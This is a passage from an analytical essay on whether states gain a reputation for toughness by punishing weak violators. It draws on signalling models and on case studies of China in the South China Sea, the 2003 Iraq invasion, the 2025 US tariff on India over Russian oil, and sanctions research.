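If they are right, observers can learn little about a large case from a small one, however much the sender sacrificed in the small one. A weak state has almost no power to set against the sender's, while a dispute with a major power involves a different balance of power and often different interests. Observers would look at the new balance. Press applies the point to wars as well, writing in a passage that Dartmouth quotes that countries which fought wars for reputation "have wasted vast sums of money and, much worse, thousands of lives". Schelling had thought the American losses in Korea were worthwhile for the sake of reputation.

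Press's critics question what the archives can prove. War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?* points out that leaders may not mention an opponent's past behaviour even when it has shaped how resolute they think the opponent is. Frank Harvey and John Mitton, in a book reviewed by Air University Press, argue that states consider an adversary's past actions as well as its present capabilities and interests. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, a review article in *World Politics*, describes a group of recent books as a step towards consensus that reputation matters, with the remaining disagreement largely about when it does.

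Observers also learn about a state's interests from its past conduct. A government that gives up $5 million in trade to punish a violation shows that enforcing the rule is worth at least $5 million to it. That may surprise observers who thought the government did not care about the rule. But a major power can infer little from this about whether the same government would give up $5 billion.

Press's evidence concerns powerful rivals that had strong reasons to study each other's forces and aims. A small state or a firm may know much less about the sender beyond its record.

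### What other weak violators need to know

The case for discounting cheap punishment depends on observers knowing that it was cheap, and they often have to guess. A sanction that looks trivial in the trade figures may have damaged a government's relations with an ally, and a sender has an incentive to exaggerate its sacrifice. Suppose an observer in the Bayesian example cannot tell whether the punishment was cheap or costly and thinks each equally likely. The observer would then expect a soft sender to punish with probability 0.5, the average of 0.9 and 0.1, and seeing the punishment would raise the observer's belief that the sender is tough from 0.30 to 0.46.

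This advantage is easily lost, because observers who know that senders prefer easy targets should suspect that any given target was easy. Major powers are the audience least likely to overlook this, because they have embassies, intelligence services and economists. Senders also reveal that a target was easy, as Asher did when he spoke to the press about Banco Delta Asia.

Another weak state needs to know only how the sender treats states like itself. On the same figures, its chance of being punished for a violation is 93 per cent whether or not it has seen the sender punish another weak state. Even after the sender has spared a major power and observers think the sender is probably soft, that chance is still about 91 per cent. Selective enforcement can therefore leave deterrence of weak states almost intact while doing nothing to deter strong ones.

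How long soft senders can deter weak violators depends on why they punish them. If punishment is worthwhile apart from its effect on reputation, they will continue after everyone knows they are soft. If they punish only to appear tough, they have less reason to continue once the pretence has failed, and weak violators who realise this may start to test them.

### Weak targets that resist for the sake of their own reputation

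The discussion so far has assumed that the target accepts its punishment. Sechser (2010) observes in *Goliath's Curse* that states usually make military threats against much weaker opponents, and that these threats often fail. He suggests that a weak target also has a reputation to protect. If it gives in, a powerful neighbour may conclude that it will give in again and come back with further demands.

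In his data on 210 threats, senders that spent more on their armed forces than the target did obtained full compliance 36.2 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for senders that spent less. Nuclear powers that threatened states without nuclear weapons succeeded in 6 of 33 cases.

Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* models the target's reasoning as two disputes in a row. Suppose the first is over something worth 1, and the sender has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war for it. A resolute target would lose 0.1 by fighting and an irresolute one would lose 0.3. If this were the only dispute, the irresolute target would hand over up to 0.9, because it can expect only 0.1 from a war (a 40 per cent chance of keeping the prize, less 0.3). A resolute target would hand over at most 0.7.

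A second dispute, worth half as much, gives the irresolute target a reason to look tough. If it gives in to the first demand, the sender learns that it is irresolute and will demand nine-tenths again. If it fights, the sender takes it for a resolute target and demands only seven-tenths next time. Looking tough is therefore worth an extra 0.1 to the target, so it will now fight rather than hand over more than 0.8 in the first dispute. If the sender still demands 0.9, the target will fight, even though it would have conceded 0.8.

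A sender that understands this can ask for less, and in the model it does, so the prospect of a second dispute doesn't by itself make the first threat more likely to fail. Something else must explain the failures. In the 2010 article, Sechser argues that strong senders tend to underestimate how much a target values its reputation, and so offer too little in return for compliance. The later model adds the simpler explanation that strong senders lose less by fighting and so can risk making larger demands. The success rates are compatible with either explanation, so they don't prove that weak targets were protecting their reputations.

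His main example is the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base, islands and a new border to protect Leningrad from a German attack, and he believed the Finns would not dare to resist. They refused his demands, and he invaded. Finland lost after more than three months and gave up more territory than he had first demanded, but the war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. In principle, accepting losses like these proves resolve. But the war also damaged the Red Army's prestige, so a state that fought it to look formidable could have ended up looking resolute but incompetent.

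Stalin wanted territory rather than to impress observers, and most exemplary punishments leave the target less able to fight back. A bank that loses access to dollars cannot defend itself as the Finns did. A target also has less reason to resist when the sender enforces a fixed rule, because it knows what compliance requires and has less reason to expect new demands afterwards. The risk of resistance is greater when the sender picks its target to impress observers. Sechser follows Schelling in arguing that a threat works only with an assurance that the target will be left in peace if it complies. A sender that advertises its readiness to strike again makes that assurance harder to believe.

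### Committing to a signal in advance

The standard theory assumes that a state chooses its signal after it knows how resolute it is. In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) ask what happens if the state commits earlier. In their model, a defender holds a prize that a challenger wants. Before learning how much it will value the prize, the defender adopts a public rule that sets how much it will spend on signals if it turns out to be resolute and how much if it doesn't. The challenger sees the rule and the spending, then decides whether to attack. If it attacks, the defender is still free to fight or give way.

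One of their numerical examples shows how much a prior commitment saves a resolute defender. The prize is worth 0.8 to an irresolute defender, which would give it up if attacked. A defender known to be resolute deters 40 per cent of challengers, so an irresolute defender would spend up to 0.32 (40 per cent of 0.8) to pass for a resolute one. Without a prior commitment, a resolute defender has to spend that much to set itself apart. With one, it can spend 0.1, the smallest amount available, because the rule forbids an irresolute defender to copy it. The challenger learns just as much from the smaller signal.

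Spending can even signal weakness instead of resolve. Under the rule with the lowest expected spending, only the less likely type spends. If the defender is probably resolute, it therefore spends nothing when it is resolute and 0.1 when it is not. With an 80 per cent chance of being resolute, its expected spending falls from 0.256 without commitment to 0.02 with it.

Sawada and colleagues compare committed spending with tying hands. Tying hands is better for a state that can create large enough audience costs, though it can also lock an irresolute state into a war it would rather have avoided. When audience costs are too small to prevent bluffing, committed spending is better for the defender however resolute it is likely to be, and war is less frequent. They note that there is little evidence that audience costs are large enough to bind a government. Their own argument is theoretical, and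 the ranking of the two strategies depends on assumptions about how strongly challengers want the prize relative to the cost of war.

They suggest that laws or automated systems could provide the commitment, and cite the American DEFCON system of alert levels as a partial precedent. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned that the Soviets would notice at once if American forces reduced their alert, which was using up large amounts of spare parts.

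A signal that requires little sacrifice can thus be informative when a soft sender cannot imitate it. But a law requiring a government to punish every minor violator would not make the government look tough, because tough and soft governments would obey it in the same way and observers could not tell them apart. To reveal resolve, the law would have to require tough and soft governments to act differently, and officials would have to follow it even when their government was soft and wanted to hide that.

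## Whom states choose to punish, and whom they spare

Governments may make examples of weak violators even if observers learn little from them, because a government acts on what it expects observers to think. To tell whether a government wanted a reputation for toughness or had one of the other three motives for punishing the weak, it helps to know which violators it left alone, what officials said in private, and whether they would have settled for quiet compliance. There is evidence of this kind on China's coercion of its neighbours in the South China Sea, the American invasion of Iraq and the American tariff on India for buying Russian oil, though there is much less on India.

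### China and the other claimants in the South China Sea

China claims every island and reef in the South China Sea. Vietnam, the Philippines, Malaysia and Brunei claim some of them too, and China considers it a violation when they build on a reef or drill for oil in waters it regards as its own. China set this rule itself, and in 2016 an international tribunal found no legal basis for its claim to historic rights over the sea's resources.

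China has punished some of these acts and let most of them pass. In *Cautious Bully* (2019), the political scientist Ketian Zhang argues that Beijing coerces a neighbour when it has a strong need to show resolve and does not depend on that neighbour for markets or supplies. The risk of pushing the neighbour into closer military cooperation with the United States affects the method China uses. When the risk is low, China may use its navy. Otherwise it relies on sanctions or on "grey-zone" coercion, which Zhang defines as physical force by civilian agencies, such as when surveillance ships ram or block foreign vessels.

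To measure China's need to show resolve, Zhang counted challenges by other claimants and searched the reports of three international news agencies. She reasoned that China feels more pressure to respond when other states are likely to have heard about a challenge. She read all 11,621 articles the search produced and removed those about China's own coercion, so that the measure would not include what she was trying to explain. To measure economic cost, she combined trade figures with what Chinese officials and analysts said about which side needed the other more. Her results fall into three periods.

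| Period | Need to show resolve | Economic cost | Risk of backlash | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–99 | High | Low | Low | Coerced, sometimes with military force |
| 2000–06 | Low | High | High | Did not coerce |
| 2007–15 | High | Low | High | Coerced without military force |

Even at its peak, the ratio of coercion to challenges stayed below 40 per cent. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a single unpunished violation destroys a sender's reputation, so a government that lets most violations pass must think either that its reputation can survive this or that observers miss some of the violations it leaves unpunished. Zhang's emphasis on news coverage suggests the second explanation.

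The three periods fit Zhang's theory but can't show which part of it is right. The need to show resolve was high whenever the economic cost of coercion was low, and vice versa, so the record would look the same if China had cared only about trade. Some of the coding is also debatable. Trade figures alone do not show that coercion became more costly in 2000, so Zhang infers it from interviews and from China's wish for a free-trade agreement with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). But China started coercing its neighbours again in 2007, two years before it finished negotiating that agreement and before international press coverage of the disputes picked up.

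Internal documents tell us more about motive because their writers had no foreign audience to impress. In the early 1990s, reports circulating inside the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences claimed that other states had begun to carve up the Spratly Islands because China had done nothing to assert its rights since 1988. In 1992, an internal publication of the State Oceanic Administration argued that great powers would keep investing in Vietnamese oil exploration in waters China claimed until China showed more resolve. These documents predate most of the coercion that Zhang counts.

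Zhang also interviewed former officials, government analysts and scholars. Some told her that China coerced one claimant to warn the rest, and they used the idiom "killing the chicken to scare the monkey". This is direct evidence of a wish to make examples, but she did most of the interviews in 2015 and 2016, and few of the interviewees had made the decisions themselves.

### Bananas and the Scarborough Shoal

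Her main case began on 10 April 2012, when a Philippine naval ship tried to arrest Chinese fishermen at the Scarborough Shoal, a reef that both countries claim. Previously, China had used diplomacy to get its fishermen released. This time the Philippine government published photographs of the men with an armed naval officer behind them, and Reuters reported on the pictures before Beijing responded.

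China sent surveillance ships, and within a month they were keeping Filipino fishermen out of the shoal. In May China stopped 1,500 containers of Philippine bananas from entering its ports, saying it had found pests. It also ended visits between ministers. Philippine media estimated the banana ban, which lasted about a month, cost growers 1 billion pesos, or about $23 million. A Chinese commerce official pointed out that trade with China made up 30 per cent of Philippine trade, while trade with the Philippines made up only 0.89 per cent of China's.

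Chinese officials were fairly open about wanting to deter other states. The overseas edition of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, wrote of creating a "Scarborough model" that would deter other transgressors. In private, a government analyst told Zhang that China needed to deter the countries around it, and another said Beijing was also thinking of Japan, with which it had a dispute over the Senkaku Islands. However, a former official involved in the incident said only that the Philippines "had done too much in the past", which sounds more like a grievance than a message to other states.

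China also wanted the shoal itself, so it might have acted the same way even if it had no interest in reputation. The Philippine ships eventually left and the Chinese ships stayed, which gave Beijing control of the disputed reef in addition to any reputation it earned.

### Why China spared Malaysia

Malaysia holds reefs and produces gas in waters that China claims, yet China has treated it much more gently and rarely coerces it. In *Chinese Coercion in the South China Sea*, a 2020 policy brief from International Security, Zhang attributes this to Malaysia rarely publicising its disputes with China. If Beijing cared only about the violations, it would have little reason to treat quiet ones differently from loud ones, so this is some of the best evidence that reputation matters to it. But Malaysia was also China's largest trading partner in Southeast Asia for much of the period Zhang studied,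 so its trade may have protected it as much as its silence did.

China's treatment of Vietnam falls somewhere in between. In 2007 and 2008, China aimed its threats at BP and ExxonMobil, which were planning to explore for oil with Vietnam. It cut the cables of Vietnamese survey ships in 2011 and rammed Vietnamese vessels in 2014, after Vietnam objected to Chinese drilling near the Paracel Islands. Against the Philippines, by contrast, China used ships, a trade ban and a diplomatic freeze all at once.

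Military weakness does not explain this order, because the Philippines has a defence treaty with the United States and Vietnam does not. Chinese analysts worried about the treaty, but they noted that the American secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, had avoided promising Manila unconditional support in the dispute. They concluded that Washington would stay out as long as China did not use its military. The Philippines was therefore a weak target for a ban on bananas but not for a naval attack, so China used economic pressure instead of military force.

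China seldom announces its sanctions, and it officially blamed the banana ban on insects. This secrecy does not fit easily with the idea that it was making examples of the states it punished. According to the policy brief, military force against Vietnam in 2011 would probably have attracted international attention, which Beijing seems to have wanted to avoid. Zhang suggests that keeping quiet about sanctions helps China get round World Trade Organization rules. Neighbouring governments could presumably guess the real reason for the ban, so China may have been able to warn them without admitting that it was a sanction.

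### Did the other claimants back down?

Zhang explains why China chose to coerce but says she does not test whether it gained a reputation for resolve. Its neighbours' later behaviour gives little sign that the coercion deterred them.

In January 2013 the Philippines took China to arbitration, which led to the 2016 ruling. In 2014 it agreed to let American forces use some of its bases, and in 2023 it added four more. President Rodrigo Duterte, who took office in 2016, set the ruling aside and sought Chinese investment. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., returned to challenging China openly. In August 2025 two Chinese ships collided near the Scarborough Shoal while chasing a Philippine coast guard vessel, and a month later China declared a nature reserve there. As chair of ASEAN in 2026, the Philippines has made a binding code of conduct for the sea one of its main aims.

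Fear of Chinese retaliation did not stop Japan, the larger observer that one of Zhang's interviewees mentioned, from buying three of the Senkaku Islands from their private owner in September 2012, months after the banana ban. The Japanese government said it wanted to keep Tokyo's nationalist governor from acquiring them, so the purchase was not simply a test of Chinese resolve.

Vietnam has gone furthest. It began large-scale dredging in 2021, and by March 2025 it had created about 70 per cent as much artificial land in the Spratlys as China had, according to the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a research programme in Washington. Malaysia has continued to produce gas, and in 2024 its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said that it would keep exploring despite Chinese protests.

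We can't tell how much more these states would have done if China had never punished anyone. Still, Vietnam's dredging is hard to reconcile with the idea that China's harsh treatment of the Philippines persuaded other states in the region to leave reefs alone. The dredging also raises a difficulty for Zhang's account of publicity, because Beijing has responded to it far more mildly than to Philippine patrols, even though researchers have published satellite images of the new land. Vietnam itself says little about the work and has become China's largest trading partner in Southeast Asia, so both the political and economic parts of her theory could explain the mild response.

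### Stronger targets, but mild sanctions

If China's leaders accepted the costly-signal argument, they would want to be seen punishing a stronger target than the Philippines. *Performing Panda* (Onstad 2024) found a shift in this direction. Onstad collected 52 cases of Chinese economic coercion against American targets between late 2012 and late 2022, and classified them by how formally China acted and how likely the target was to give in.

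During Xi Jinping's first term as leader, China used consumer boycotts that the government could disown. Early in his second term, it pressured companies that wanted access to Chinese customers and tended to apologise quickly. The clothing chain Gap, for example, withdrew a shirt it did not sell in China. Later, China passed formal sanctions laws and began to name members of the American government as targets. Onstad argues that Xi wanted audiences at home and abroad to see China as a powerful state, and that confronting a target unlikely to yield shows more resolve than pressuring a retailer.

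The sanctions did little harm. In January 2021 China sanctioned 28 officials of the first Trump administration on their last day in office. It sanctioned Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, after she visited Taiwan in 2022, but not the members of two congressional delegations that followed. It did not carry out its threats in 2016 and 2019 against companies that had made weapons for Taiwan. Onstad therefore calls the coercion largely performative and attributes its mildness to the two countries' economic dependence on each other.

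Her evidence also shows why a target's strength is a poor measure of how much a punishment hurts the sender. The United States is the strongest target China could choose, but banning a retiring official from visiting does China almost no harm. By the logic of costly signals, observers should learn no more from this than from a ban on bananas. Many of the measures also responded to similar American ones, so China may have been retaliating rather than trying to set an example. Only five of the events she plotted come from Xi's first term, so there is little evidence for the early part of the trend.

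China later acted on one of the threats she describes. In 2019 a Chinese state newspaper warned that Beijing might stop selling the United States rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, but China did not do so then. In April 2025, during a new tariff war, it restricted exports of several of them. This punishment could hurt both sides, and it soon affected which countries Washington was willing to punish over Russian oil.

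### Why Afghanistan was not a big enough example

The United States attacked Afghanistan in October 2001 because its Taliban government had sheltered al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks of 11 September. Some American officials had already decided that this would not convince anyone of American toughness.

Butt (2019), in *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?*, calls the invasion a "performative war", one that a state fights mainly to show others its strength. He argues that the September 11 attacks humiliated the world's most powerful state, and that its leaders believed only a military victory could restore the fear that had deterred challengers. In his view, they chose Iraq because Saddam Hussein had openly defied the United States since losing the Gulf War in 1991.

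Several of the documents he cites are private. On the evening of 11 September, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said the United States needed to bomb "something else" besides Afghanistan to prove that it would not be pushed around. Two days later he noted that Iraq, unlike Afghanistan, had infrastructure and armed forces worth destroying, and that the damage might make other governments rethink their support for terrorists. On 18 September his under-secretary, Douglas Feith, warned in a memo that attacking only the smallest state sponsor of the terrorist network could look like "a sign of weakness rather than strength". By the end of the month Rumsfeld had proposed to the president that the United States aim for new regimes in Afghanistan and one or two other important states, to help change policies elsewhere.

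These officials had noticed the problem in the earlier Bayesian example. Almost any American government would have attacked Afghanistan after 11 September, so an attack there could not show whether a government was tough or soft. Rumsfeld went further in a memo to the president, quoted in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Article Review Forum 110* (2019), a pair of scholarly reviews of Butt's article. Because the world expected an attack on Afghanistan, he suggested striking somewhere else first, preferably in South America or Southeast Asia.

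A useful example had to look formidable but be beatable. Iraq had a large army and a leader famous for defiance, but it had no usable air force, and years of sanctions had left its troops badly equipped. A sender trying to build a reputation at little risk gains most from punishing a target that observers overrate, because they will think the sender is taking a greater risk than it believes it is.

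A senior intelligence official told Butt that Rumsfeld and Vice President Dick Cheney subscribed to the "Ledeen Doctrine", named after a conservative writer, which holds that every ten years or so the United States should throw some small country against a wall to show that it means business. This argument for punishing weak states conflicts with the memos complaining that Afghanistan was too small. The memos are better evidence, because the official was describing other people's thinking more than a decade later.

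The Bush administration spared North Korea, which the president had grouped with Iraq and Iran in an "axis of evil". North Korea expelled international inspectors in December 2002 and announced the next month that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Washington chose to negotiate with North Korea, which was much closer than Iraq to having a bomb and could also shell Seoul, the South Korean capital.

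### Was Iraq invaded for its weapons?

The main rival explanation is that the administration feared Saddam would acquire nuclear weapons and decided to fight him while he was still weak. Even if no third party is watching, a state that expects an enemy to grow stronger has reason to attack early, and may reject any deal because it doubts the enemy will keep its word.

Butt thinks the evidence for this explanation depends too heavily on what officials said in public while trying to sell the war. In early 2002, American intelligence agencies did not rank Iraq among their five most pressing concerns. Between November 2002 and March 2003, United Nations inspectors visited more than 500 suspected sites and found no revived nuclear programme. A government worried about weapons should have been reassured, but the United States invaded anyway. It also turned down several Iraqi offers made through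 intermediaries, including one to let American troops or FBI agents search the country. Feith told a senior commander that in planning for Iraq "we cannot accept surrender".

That remark supports Butt's account, since a government that wanted only disarmament should have welcomed a surrender. The rejected offers are weaker evidence, because officials would also have rejected them if they thought Saddam would resume his programmes as soon as the inspectors left. Butt accepts that the weapons explanation is hard to rule out.

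Butt's two reviewers find the performative account plausible but aren't fully convinced. Richard Hanania says the article has no "smoking gun" and that some of its most vivid quotations come from people outside the administration, such as Henry Kissinger. He also thinks Butt understates the role of ideology. About 97 per cent of Republicans in Congress voted to authorise the war, compared with 43 per cent of Democrats, so a Democratic president might not have felt the same need for it. The other reviewer, Jeremy Pressman, argues that domestic pressure for a war with Iraq had been building long before 2001.

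Fear and reputation could also have worked together. Butt quotes a journalist's account that Cheney wanted to head off future dangers from Baghdad "or anywhere else in the viewing audience". On this view, the invasion was meant to protect the United States from several hostile states by making an example of one. The memos show that important officials thought this way, but not that the United States would have left Saddam in power if nobody had been watching.

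### The lessons that Libya, Iran and North Korea drew

Libya is the best case for the claim that the invasion of Iraq frightened other governments. It approached British intelligence in March 2003, as the war was about to begin. On 19 December, six days after American soldiers captured Saddam, it announced that it would give up its chemical and nuclear weapons programmes.

Libya had been trying to escape sanctions for years before the invasion of Iraq. Martin Indyk, who had taken part in secret talks with Libyan officials for the Clinton administration, wrote in 2004 that they had offered in 1999 to give up Libya's weapons programmes. Libya also did not stop its nuclear work immediately after the invasion. In October 2003, American and allied officials intercepted a ship carrying parts for Libya's uranium centrifuges. The war may have affected the timing, and perhaps made Muammar Gaddafi,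 Libya's ruler, more willing to accept inspections, but he already had reasons to want a deal.

In 2007, American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. They attributed the halt mainly to international scrutiny and pressure after the exposure of Iran's secret nuclear work, though the timing also fits fear of invasion. Iran kept the ability to enrich uranium and resumed enrichment in 2006, when much of the American army was tied down in neighbouring Iraq.

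North Korea drew the opposite conclusion from the one the United States wanted. In April 2003 its foreign ministry said the Iraq war showed that accepting disarmament through inspections invites an attack, and that only a powerful military deterrent could prevent one. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006. After NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi in 2011, it cited Libya as well as Iraq as a warning against giving up nuclear weapons. It had reasons to want a bomb long before 2003, so these statements may partly be excuses, but its conclusion was sensible for a state that had just watched the United States invade the weaker of two enemies.

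A punishment can thus convince observers that the sender is willing to fight, yet fail to deter them if it also shows them how to avoid being punished themselves. The occupation of Iraq made deterrence even harder for the United States. The loss of nearly 4,500 soldiers showed that the country would accept heavy losses, but the occupation also used up troops and public support that it would have needed to threaten anyone else. Treisman thought this kind of resource shortage could make fighting for a reputation self-defeating.

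### The tariff on India for buying Russian oil

On 6 August 2025 President Donald Trump ordered an extra 25 per cent tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil during Russia's war in Ukraine. The tariff took effect on 27 August. Together with an earlier 25 per cent tariff imposed for other reasons, it raised the rate on many Indian exports to 50 per cent.

When Trump punished India for importing Russian oil, China was importing more. In 2024 China imported about 2.2 million barrels of Russian crude a day, compared with about 1.8 million for India. According to the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a research group based in Finland, China had bought 47 per cent of Russia's crude exports since December 2022 and India 38 per cent. In his order, Trump told the commerce secretary to find out which other countries were importing Russian oil and recommend whether to punish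 them too. When reporters asked why he had singled out India, Trump replied that it had been only eight hours and that they would see a lot more.

He did not impose an equivalent tariff on China. After meeting President Vladimir Putin in Alaska on 15 August, he said he did not need to think about one for the moment. In September he proposed that NATO members jointly impose tariffs of 50 to 100 per cent on China, but they did not.

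Officials gave different reasons for penalising India and sparing China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Russia's share of China's oil imports had risen only from 13 to 16 per cent since the invasion of Ukraine, while its share of India's had risen from under 1 per cent to as much as 42 per cent. He accused Indian companies of profiteering by refining the cheap crude and reselling it. The order itself objected to India's imports of Russian oil and did not mention how fast they had grown, although a rule based on growth would have been coherent. Secretary of State Marco Rubio warned that penalising Chinese refiners could raise world oil prices. Vice President JD Vance said China was more complicated because the US relationship with it affected many things unrelated to Russia.

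Vance's explanation fits the pattern of trade dependence. The United States buys nearly a fifth of India's goods exports, but India supplies less than 3 per cent of American imports. Washington also exempted Indian medicines and smartphones from the tariff. China could retaliate far more effectively. Its rare-earth controls had already interrupted production at some American car plants that spring, and on 11 August, five days after the order against India, Trump extended a truce in the trade war with Beijing. India was a weak target in the sense used here, although it is a nuclear power with one of the world's largest economies.

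Ease of punishment can't be the whole explanation, because Turkey and Hungary would have been easier to punish than India, yet both bought large amounts of Russian oil and escaped a similar tariff. In November, Hungary also received a one-year exemption from American sanctions on Russian energy after its prime minister, a political ally of Trump, visited the White House. Washington was also in a trade dispute with India, particularly over access to Indian farm markets, and the oil tariff gave it something to bargain with.

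It is also unclear whether the administration was trying to make an example of India. The order's reference to other buyers reads like a warning, and so does Trump's promise of more to come. But Trump also described the tariff as a blow to Russia, whose income would fall if India stopped buying. The tariff could serve that aim by changing India's conduct, even if it deterred no other buyer. No public memo comparable to Rumsfeld's shows which aim mattered more.

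If the tariff was meant as a warning to other buyers, China ignored it. India did not give way quickly either. Its foreign ministry called the tariff unfair and pointed out that other countries were buying Russian oil in their own interest. Ship-tracking data showed that India imported around 1.6 million barrels of Russian crude a day in September and October. Imports fell sharply in December, after the United States had imposed sanctions on Russia's two largest oil companies, Rosneft and Lukoil. Those sanctions also threatened anyone who dealt with the two companies, and some Chinese state oil companies suspended purchases of seaborne Russian oil. Threatening Chinese buyers directly thus affected them in a way that punishing India had not.

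In February 2026 Trump removed the oil tariff as part of a trade deal, saying that India had committed to stop importing Russian oil. The Indian government was more guarded and spoke of diversifying its supplies. As Indian refiners bought less of the discounted Russian crude, refiners in China, which Washington had spared, bought more. Ship-tracking firms estimated that China's seaborne imports of Russian crude reached a record that month.

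Later that month the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law Trump had used did not authorise tariffs, which removed the legal basis for a similar tariff on China. In March, with war in the Persian Gulf disrupting oil supplies, the Treasury temporarily allowed Indian refiners to buy Russian oil already at sea.

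## What observers learn from the punishment of others

China kept buying Russian oil after the United States punished India for doing the same. We can't tell from one case whether China ignored the example because India was easy to punish or would have ignored any example. Studies of many cases can provide better evidence, but they have to test both whether observers change their conduct after seeing how a country treated someone else and whether punishments that are easy to impose affect them less than difficult ones. Research on sanctions has concentrated on the first question.

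### Do threatened states look at how others fared?

A government threatened with American sanctions wants to know whether the United States is bluffing. Peterson, in *Sending a Message* (2013), studied American sanctions threats between 1971 and 2000 to see whether targets considered how the United States had recently dealt with other states that resisted it. He found strong evidence that targets gave in less often when the United States had just backed down from a threat against another state, and somewhat weaker evidence that they gave in more often when it had just imposed sanctions.

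Kreps and Wilson's model has the same asymmetry, since leniency destroys a reputation while punishment only preserves it. But Peterson's result could have another cause. The United States may have backed down because its exporters had learned to lobby against sanctions, and that lobbying would help every later target, whatever the target thought of American resolve. Peterson also compares imposing sanctions with backing down, without separating weak earlier targets from strong ones.

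The United States sometimes backed down for reasons specific to a strong target. *Reputations in Economic Coercion* (Kleinberg, 2008) gives an example. After the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, Congress argued every year over whether to withdraw the favourable tariff treatment that Chinese goods had received since 1980. A business council estimated that withdrawal could eliminate 100,000 American jobs. The United States never carried out the threat, and in 1994 President Clinton stopped making trade conditional on human rights. Two years later, the economist Rudi Dornbusch complained that the world now assumed the United States would not back its own interests.

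A small country that received an American threat in 1995 might have concluded from this episode, as Dornbusch feared, that American threats were empty. Or it might have noticed that far fewer American jobs depended on its trade than on China's, and expected harsher treatment than China had received. Researchers cannot distinguish these reactions if they record the episode only as a threat that Washington failed to carry out.

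Kleinberg tested the general idea on a large collection of sanctions threats and found that a sender's record of carrying out threats against states that defied it made its later threats more effective. She looked at the sender's record overall, with the particular target, and in trade disputes alone. All three measure how consistently a sender follows through, so a government could in principle build an excellent record by threatening only states that it could sanction with almost no loss to itself.

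Governments choose their targets with some care. Peksen and Peterson (2016) report in *Sanctions and Alternate Markets* that the United States was less likely to use sanctions between 1950 and 2005 when the target's allies had large economies, because the target could redirect its lost trade to them. The states it sanctioned are therefore not a fair sample of the states that offended it. If most of them were easy targets, observers who discount punishment that is easy to impose would have learned little from these cases. This might explain why Peterson's evidence on imposed sanctions is the weaker half of his result, but the evidence would look the same if observers gave little weight to any sanctions.

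### Warnings to states that nobody has threatened

Punishing one state as an example is supposed to deter others from offending in the first place, before they receive any threat. In *What Economic Sanctions Signal*, Venteicher (2009) noted that researchers had assumed this for decades from case studies and small comparisons, and he tested it statistically. He used American sanctions because other governments were most likely to notice them. He then examined whether relations with Washington changed after the sanctions for two groups of states with reason to pay attention, those in the target's region and those that also abused human rights.

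Venteicher found no direct evidence that governments responded to the warning. He thought that his data might have been too crude to detect a response, or that governments had understood the warning and ignored it.

Peterson (2014) asked a narrower question in *Taking the cue* and got a more positive answer. He examined whether abusive governments treated their own citizens differently after the United States had sanctioned another state over human rights. He looked at physical integrity rights, such as freedom from torture and political killing, between 1976 and 2000. Sanctions on others encouraged leaders to improve their conduct, or at least not to let it get worse, when they saw themselves as sufficiently similar to the target. Venteicher could have missed this effect because a frightened government might well torture fewer prisoners without becoming friendlier to Washington. That can't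 fully explain the difference, though, because he also tried human rights ratings as an outcome.

Peterson's finding about similarity supports the idea that a sender can frighten small states by punishing a small state. It offers less support for using the same punishment to frighten a major power, which might commit the same abuses as the target yet have little reason to expect the same penalty. The finding doesn't show which kind of similarity would matter to a major power.

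Some of the clearest evidence comes from trade in dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In *Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences*, Peterson (2021) examined exports of these goods between countries after the Cold War. He focused on American sanctions that such exports would directly undermine, such as those over nuclear weapons or sponsorship of terrorism. Third countries exported fewer dual-use goods to states under these sanctions. He suggests that their governments enforced export controls more strictly to avoid appearing to obstruct American policy, and that their firms saw the trade as riskier.

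These exporters were deciding whether to trade with the target, not whether to commit the same offence. A firm that stops selling machine tools to a country with a secret nuclear programme has learned that helping the country is risky, but not what would happen if its own government built a bomb. The study shows that third parties adjust to American sanctions, but it does not separate weak targets from strong ones or measure what the sanctions cost the United States.

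Early and Peterson (2024), in *The Enforcement of U.S. Economic Sanctions and Global De-risking Behavior*, came closer to observing how punishing one party affects others. They studied the penalties that the United States imposes for violating its sanctions. Between 2003 and 2015, more frequent and severe penalties were associated with significant declines in trade between third countries and sanctioned states, even when the offender had no connection with either country. For example, a penalty on a British bank might precede a fall in trade between Turkey and Iran.

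This is a correlation, and a government that is increasing its penalties may also be pressing foreign companies in other ways. It still suggests that punishing one offender can make others more careful. But the companies that do this trade can't retaliate as a state can, and neither could the banks that dropped North Korean customers after the action against Banco Delta Asia. The severity of a penalty also doesn't show how much the sender sacrificed, since a fine can ruin a firm and still bring money into the US Treasury.

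Zeng and Peterson (2025), in *Alliances, state preferences, and trade networks*, found that between 1997 and 2015 American allies exported more controlled dual-use goods than other countries did to buyers not under American sanctions, but no more than other countries did to buyers under sanctions. Allies might expect leniency because punishing them would damage a relationship that Washington values, but they evidently did not exploit this. They may have feared Washington, but they may also have agreed with it about who should have the goods.

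### Threatening friends over nuclear weapons

A government can show more resolve by punishing a country that it needs. In the late 1970s, the US Congress passed laws threatening to cut off support to countries that pursued nuclear weapons, including friendly ones. Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, a profile of a political scientist who has studied this policy, reports that nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since.

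In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) argues that the threat of sanctions explains much of the decline in nuclear proliferation, even though sanctions rarely stopped a programme that was already under way. Suppose that ten countries want nuclear weapons, and the threat deters the eight that depend on American trade and protection. The other two start programmes and continue them despite sanctions. Anyone who looked only at imposed sanctions would count two failures and miss the eight successes.

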